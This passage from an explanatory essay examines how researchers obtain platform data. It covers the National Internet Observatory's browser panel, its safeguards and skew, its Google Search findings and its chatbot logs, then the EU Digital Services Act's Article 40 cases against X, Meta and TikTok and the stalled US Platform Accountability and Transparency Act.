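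Collecting data from participants also exposes people who never agreed to take part. If a participant's Facebook page includes a friend's post about an illness, a copy of the page reveals the friend's illness. IRBs typically consider only the risks to participants. The Facebook apps that lost access to friends' data in 2015 also exposed people who had not agreed, and a project that studies what people see on social networks cannot entirely avoid doing so.

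Meyer and colleagues respond with a "Swiss cheese" model. Any safeguard can fail, so they combine many and hope that some will catch what others miss. Researchers must describe the risks of a study to everyone it might affect, including bystanders and whole social groups. The team limits each project to the data it needs, monitors the servers for signs of copying and audits some projects at random. It can expel researchers who break the rules and report them to their IRB or funders. Participants get reminders that they are enrolled and can look up the projects that use the data, so they can reconsider taking part as circumstances change.

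This is self-regulation, as Lazer and his co-authors had recommended in 2009, but it suits the Observatory better than it suited Facebook, because here the researchers control the data. The weak point is withdrawal, because participants may leave at any time but the Observatory keeps their data indefinitely. The team says it needs to distinguish people who have opted in from those who have opted out, which justifies keeping an email address but hardly justifies keeping a browsing history. Bystanders cannot withdraw at all, since they don't know they are in the data.

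### Who joins and who stays

As of April 2026, the National Internet Observatory had collected browsing data from about 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 were active. Participation had been higher around the 2024 election, when about 7,000 people answered each of two surveys. In slides from that period, Quintana Mathé put the average recruitment cost at about $50 per participant and attrition at roughly 21% a month.

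At that rate, half of any group of recruits has left after three months. Keeping 2,500 people active would require about 525 new recruits every month, at a cost of about $26,000. Losses are probably uneven, with many people leaving early and a core group staying on. Still, researchers who want to follow the same people for years will have trouble. Of the 1,282 participants who completed the June 2024 survey, only 824 completed the next one in August.

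The panel did not look much like the country, either. Quintana Mathé compared it with national averages and, for ideology, with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters:

| Group | Active participants | National benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Black | 20% | 14% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7% | 22% |
| Liberal, including slightly | 46% | 33% |
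| Conservative, including slightly | 26% | 40% |

Researchers can partly correct such gaps by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. But weighting won't help if people who let a university record their browsing behave differently from people of the same age and politics who refuse. Many participants were also professional survey takers, who may spend their time online in unusual ways. The team hoped to add a random sample with the survey organisation NORC, and to compare its browsing data with data from the audience-measurement firms Nielsen and Comscore.

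### The study of Google Search

A skewed panel is a serious problem for estimating how many Americans visit a website, but it matters less when researchers compare what people saw with what the same people chose. Ronald Robertson, Lazer and colleagues made that comparison for Google Search in a study published in *Nature* in 2023, before outside researchers could use the Observatory.

The researchers wanted to know whether Google steers people towards news that suits their politics. Tanner Stening of the university's news service reported that participants answered surveys and installed a custom browser extension during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. The extension recorded the web addresses that Google showed each user (exposure) and the addresses the user went to (engagement). The researchers could then compare three sets of websites for each person: those in the search results, those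 the person followed from Google, and those the person visited by any route.

Strong partisans on both sides saw similar rates of partisan and unreliable news in their Google search results, but they differed in which news they went on to visit. In both election years, participants followed and visited more news that matched their politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them. The researchers concluded that users' own choices, rather than Google's algorithm, were mainly responsible.

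Facebook's researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the news feed in 2015, and part of Sandvig's objection to that study applies here too, because people can click only on results that Google has already selected. But the gap also appeared across all the sites people visited, including those they reached without Google. Unlike the Facebook study, this one was done by outsiders, who measured exposure on a dominant platform without depending on the company for data. Their findings favoured Google, which makes it harder to dismiss such research as a campaign against the platforms.

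Lazer's lab later repeated the analysis with Observatory data from May 2023 to April 2024. The repeat included about three times as many users as the original study and found the same patterns. Quintana Mathé reported that it took a few weeks, while the original took years. Those weeks don't include the time spent building the system and recording a year of browsing, so the comparison slightly favors the Observatory. But other researchers can now use the same data without repeating that work. The lab can also rerun the test regularly to see whether a change at Google has altered the result, much as Lazer urged in 2015.

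The lab then compared Google with Facebook and found that the proportion of unreliable sites was three times as high among the news sites people reached from Facebook as among those they reached from Google. That comparison covers what people clicked, so it cannot separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the tastes of its users and their friends. A repeat of the Google study by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than a repeat by Lazer's own lab.

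### What users cannot show

Data collected from users cover only what happens on their screens. In 2015 Facebook's researchers could compare the news that friends shared with the news that reached the feed. An outside panel could record the stories that appeared and the clicks on them, but not the stories the algorithm left out. If the Observatory had existed in 2020, its researchers might have noticed a sudden fall in untrustworthy news on Facebook, but they could not have known which emergency measures Meta had switched on. Researchers need the company's cooperation, or a law requiring access, to get such internal records.

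Outsiders cannot run experiments on a company's own ranking either, but they can sometimes alter what reaches the user. Agarwal and Sen built a browser extension to measure the effect of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They explained in a podcast interview, Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that they used an extension because they lacked the access to Google that a large experiment would need. They collected data from about a thousand people. According to the trade publication PPC Land, hiding the summaries sent more traffic to outside websites and did not measurably change people's satisfaction with their searches. An experiment like this changes the page for only a small number of people, so it cannot show how websites would respond if Google removed the summaries for everyone.

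Companies can also dispute what a panel finds. The Pew Research Center studied AI Overviews using 68,879 searches from people who had agreed to share their browsing. PPC Land reported that Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Google may have been right, but only Google has the full record of searches that could show whether it was.

SIGCOMM's *NIO-VE*, the outline of a tutorial for network researchers, warns that getting access to the Observatory can also take months because a university's lawyers have to approve the data agreement. The Observatory tells participants that journalists may apply too, but its call for proposals is restricted to academic institutions, so journalists who lost CrowdTangle have gained little from it so far. It has made at least one exception to the restriction, approving two projects from Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking non-profit.

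The panel also covers only the United States. Meyer and colleagues hoped that other countries would build their own versions so that researchers could compare them. Germany's GESIS institute has developed a similar open-source system, described in *GESIS Surf* (2026), and offers browsing data from it through an archive.

### Chatbot conversations and an expired grant

The Observatory's extension went into use in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between January and mid-September 2024, 31.4% of active participants visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot at least once. Younger participants were more likely to use ChatGPT, and older ones were more likely to use Copilot. These figures are old and the panel was not representative, so they are a poor guide to how many Americans use chatbots today.

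The conversations themselves are more valuable. By June 2026, researchers could apply to study what participants typed into ChatGPT and Gemini and the replies they received, according to the National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026), a workshop announcement. Only the company and the user can see a chat, as with a news feed. AI companies publish reports on how people use their products, but in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel's objection: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The workshop announcement lists phone app and social media data as still to come, although Twitter and Facebook closing off data access was a large part of the case for the Observatory.

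Researchers have taken up the chatbot data quickly. The list of approved projects was empty when Quintana Mathé showed it on a slide. By July 2026, the National Internet Observatory's *Approved Projects* contained 53 entries, more than half of them about chatbots or AI in search. A Stanford team is examining the quality of AI summaries on health searches. Researchers at Purdue are studying how people treat a chatbot after an update disrupts its memory and personality, and researchers at Northwestern are studying whether chatbots narrow the way people explore their own politics, religion or mental health. The list gives the projects' aims but no results, so the repeat of the Google study remains the clearest demonstration of what the Observatory can do. Chat logs will also put more strain on the Observatory's safeguards, because people ask chatbots about their marriages and their spouses have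 not signed consent forms.

The project's funding is now in doubt. Its $16.2 million NSF award ran until 30 September 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of government grants. Wilson's list of his own grants, *Funding*, gives the same end date for a $500,000 supplement included in that total and shows no later grant for the Observatory. The prospects for another are poor. The award came from a division of NSF's social science directorate. McMurray (2026) reported in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* that NSF had proposed to close that directorate and that none of the $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities NSF announced that August came from it.

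That same month, the Observatory was telling participants that the study had no planned end. Its design protects it if a platform withdraws an API, but it still needs funding for servers and constant recruitment. If recruitment stopped and people kept leaving at the 2024 rate, only about a quarter of the active panel would remain after six months.

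## The EU Digital Services Act and proposals in the United States

Volunteers in the National Internet Observatory can share what appeared on their screens, but only a platform has records of what it left out of a feed or changed internally. Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to those records by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to share data with outsiders. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

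Researchers can use Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU, meaning serious social harms linked to one of these services. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone using the service can already see, such as politicians' posts. Researchers can't copy millions of posts by hand, so they need an API or permission to scrape (collect pages automatically). They apply directly to the company. They must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what the project needs. People at non-profit groups can qualify, not only those at universities. The company must then supply the data without undue delay, and in real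 time where technically possible.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, who work on a project tracking how researchers fare under Article 40, stress that this includes exposure data, the records of what people saw as they scrolled. Because such records are sensitive, a national regulator decides who gets them. An applicant must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves her for a stated project, she becomes a vetted researcher, and the regulator asks the company to give her the data.

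The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements a law. It adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October.

### A request for TikTok's election data

In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after a little-known candidate with a large following on TikTok won the first round. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their three-person team from two Dutch universities tried to find out what part paid promotion had played in the result. They were looking for public posts that TikTok's API failed to deliver and for internal records, including the content users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for moderators. They applied through the EU's online portal on the day it opened.

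A researcher can apply to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The team chose the Dutch regulator. But TikTok's base is in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision. According to *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, a review by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 large services that the law then covered.

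The Irish regulator normally has 80 working days to respond. The team received its refusal on 19 February 2026. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions, and the team had failed five of them. They had not shown well enough that they were free of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. They had not justified the data and the period they asked for, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal information. They also failed to prove that they worked at universities, because they sent the documents in a language the regulator doesn't accept.

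Two of the three applicants had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. But they applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, and they prepared the request as they would a grant application. Goanta and Iamnitchi now think of it as a legal filing by a university, and say the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to be involved from the start. A sociologist at a small university may not have access to such staff.

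Suppose a better-prepared team asks for logs of the political videos that TikTok showed Romanian users in the three weeks before the vote. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which names the data and sets the conditions of access. TikTok might have to send the researchers the logs, or let them analyse the logs in a secure enclave run by TikTok or a third party. TikTok can't refuse outright, but it can ask for changes, for instance because it doesn't hold some of the data. It can also propose mediation, though the regulator still decides. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from another Irish law firm, adds that a company may be able to appeal under Irish broadcasting law. The regulator can withdraw access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

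In September 2026, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS, who said that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data.

Regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In 2025 the Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers, who expected to file 448 applications in the first six months, Mason Hayes & Curran report. The EU total after slightly more than six months was about a ninth of what those researchers had planned. Funding may be part of the reason. Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants must show who funds the project, but funders usually want to know that the data will be available before they pay.

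### Findings against X, Meta and TikTok

The public-data route has been open since 2023. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the other two grounds were X's paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its poor archive of advertisements.

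Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* lists four failings: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed their applications badly, gave those it accepted too little data for too short a time, and banned them from scraping. The Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission's reasoning matters beyond X because it concluded that a platform can't use high prices to keep researchers out, reject them because of their location, or ban scraping by contract.

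X's first proposed remedies were inadequate, as Samuel (2026) recounts in *X's Data Access Remedies*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a second set, in which X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data. X has six months to deliver and must submit to an outside audit, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X is also asking an EU court to annul the Commission's decision against it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support that challenge, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. If X wins on the researcher-access ground, the Commission will lose its only formal ruling on what Article 40(12) requires.

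In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. A company can contest preliminary findings or offer binding commitments, and only a final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta settled a separate case about reporting illegal content on 30 November 2026, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, reported that the findings on researcher access were still unresolved after thirteen months.

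Access seems to have improved. TikTok accepted 34% of researchers' applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. Klinger and colleagues took these figures from the companies' own disclosures, which don't give common reasons for refusal, so better applications may explain some of the rise. Seventeen researchers who applied to X reported waiting an average of 69 days for a decision, compared with 32 days for the thirteen who applied to TikTok. These groups are small and self-selected, but a researcher who waits ten weeks for access to posts about an election may not get it until the campaign is over.

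### Clean rooms and the Meta Content Library

Meta offers public Facebook and Instagram posts through the Meta Content Library, a searchable archive that it opened in 2023 and presented as the successor to CrowdTangle. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply for access, but for-profit newsrooms can't. To analyse posts in bulk, researchers must work in a clean room, a secure computing environment where Meta sets the terms.

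This protects users' data much as the Observatory's enclave does. But a university sets the rules at the Observatory, whereas Meta sets the rules here and has an interest in what researchers find about it. Researchers who can't export posts will find it hard to combine them with a survey of the same users or with posts from TikTok. Another team can check the work only if Meta grants it access and the archive still holds the same posts.

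Researchers in a clean room also cannot easily tell whether the data are complete. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, compared the Facebook links data released through Social Science One with a report Facebook had published separately and discovered that the data left out about half of US users. Outside data are therefore useful even when a company cooperates, and panels like the Observatory's could provide some.

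The delegated act removes some of these constraints for vetted researchers. A company may still run the enclave, but the regulator sets the conditions. The company should not restrict which analytical software researchers use or impose its own rules on storing or deleting data. These protections apply only to non-public data, so someone using the Content Library for public posts has to rely on the Commission's case against Meta.

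### How the Act compares with the 2020 article

Lazer's connection with the Act is one of ideas. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, less than four months after the 2020 article appeared, but it had begun consulting the public that June. The Northeastern initiative that he leads later held a conference, in 2024, with data access among its themes. The Act nonetheless covers much of what the article had asked for:

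| Request in 2020 | What the Act provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to give access | A duty to supply public data, and non-public data when a regulator asks | Any duty for research unrelated to systemic risks in the EU |
| Independence from companies | Regulators decide who gets non-public data | Companies still screen requests for public data |
| Auditing | Scraping of public data, outside audits, and research on companies' own safeguards | A right to run experiments on a platform |
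| Ethics safeguards | Data protection law and security checks | Ethics review as a condition, or consent from the people in the data |
| Data built for research | Catalogues, codebooks and records of changes | Data collected for research in the first place |

The European rules say that companies should give vetted researchers changelogs along with the data. The changelogs may be the most useful part, since outsiders lacked them for both Google Flu Trends and the 2020 news feed experiment. Article 40(4) also covers research into whether a company's measures against a risk work. If Meta introduced emergency measures for a European election, a team could ask for their dates and effects, which it could not do for an American election.

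Companies should also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers no longer have to guess what to request. Michael Wagner encountered that problem when he observed Meta's election project. But Weller has found the catalogues superficial so far.

Article 40 gives researchers access to platform data only to study systemic risks, which excludes much of computational social science. Someone who studies friendship on Instagram out of curiosity does not qualify unless she can link the project to a harm. The Act is designed for research on how platforms affect society, but Lazer also wanted to use their data to understand society itself. The Commission rejected X's narrow reading of systemic risk, so the scope of the requirement isn't fixed, but regulators cannot remove it.

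Researchers outside the EU can apply for data under the Digital Services Act. A political scientist in Boston, for example, could request TikTok's exposure logs for a German election by applying directly to the regulator in the country where TikTok has its EU base. If the logs contained personal data, she would need a lawful way to transfer them out of the EU or would have to analyse them in an enclave. She could not use the Act to study an election in Massachusetts. But Klinger and colleagues think basic research on how platforms work may also qualify, and what a team learns about a ranking algorithm in Europe may hold elsewhere.

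### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The main proposal for an American law on researcher access to platform data, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, drew on a plan by Nathaniel Persily, one of the founders of Social Science One. Senators from both parties announced it in December 2021. A group led by Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced a revised version in June 2023.

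Under the bill, researchers would submit projects to the National Science Foundation. If it approved a project, the platform would have to provide the data under privacy and security rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a company that refused. Platforms would also have to publish more about advertisements, widely shared posts and content moderation. Early versions would have shielded researchers from lawsuits for responsibly scraping public data. The bill would have allowed and mandated access, as the 2020 article had recommended.

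Neither chamber voted on the bill, and the 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A new version would face worse conditions because the National Science Foundation is pulling back from social science and the Justice Department is backing X against the European Commission.

Companies would also probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make anyone speak. In September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to give their opinions on contested subjects. A duty to share logs of which videos a platform showed to which users should be easier to defend, because those logs express no opinion. A demand for a company's internal guidelines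 on hate speech would be closer to what the court rejected.

### Objections to compulsory access

American officials have called the European law censorship. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision on X, calling it a "secret censorship ruling", although the Commission was required to publish it anyway. This is a weak objection to Article 40, because giving a researcher data doesn't remove anyone's post. Freedom of expression is also on the list of systemic risks, so someone who suspects a platform of silencing lawful opinions can use Article 40 to investigate. The charge applies better to other parts of the Act, such as the duty to reduce broadly defined harms. The Justice Department also argues that the Commission is regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replies that the EU has a sovereign right to protect its citizens,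 and X does serve millions of them.

State influence over research is a more serious worry. Lawmakers have chosen which harms count, and a regulator can reject a project or end it. A government that disliked a line of research might use this power against it. Supporters can reply that the regulators are independent, must give reasons for a refusal, and can be challenged in court by applicants. Companies that turned researchers away before 2023 did not have to offer any of these protections. Regulators must also publish an overview of each request they send to a platform. They would be easier to hold to account if they also published their refusals, where political bias would be most likely to appear.

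Platforms have good reason to protect some of their secrets, because a spammer or competitor who learned exactly how a ranking system works could exploit it. Under the European rules, commercial interests are not automatic grounds for refusing researchers data, but they can justify stricter confidentiality or access through a secure enclave. This approach is sensible but may be hard to apply. Matheson expects confidentiality claims to be among the hardest for the regulator to judge, and a company will always know more about its own systems than the official who has to decide whether its fears are genuine.

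The companies told the Commission that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller observed that the same companies sell such data to paying customers. That makes their motives suspect, but the privacy risk is real. The data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an academic's app, and millions of people whose records go into an exposure log will not have agreed to take part in a study. Strict vetting is the best answer to this risk, but it is also why so few researchers have been approved. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own request failed partly on security, still defend the high standard, writing that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get data this sensitive without strict safeguards.
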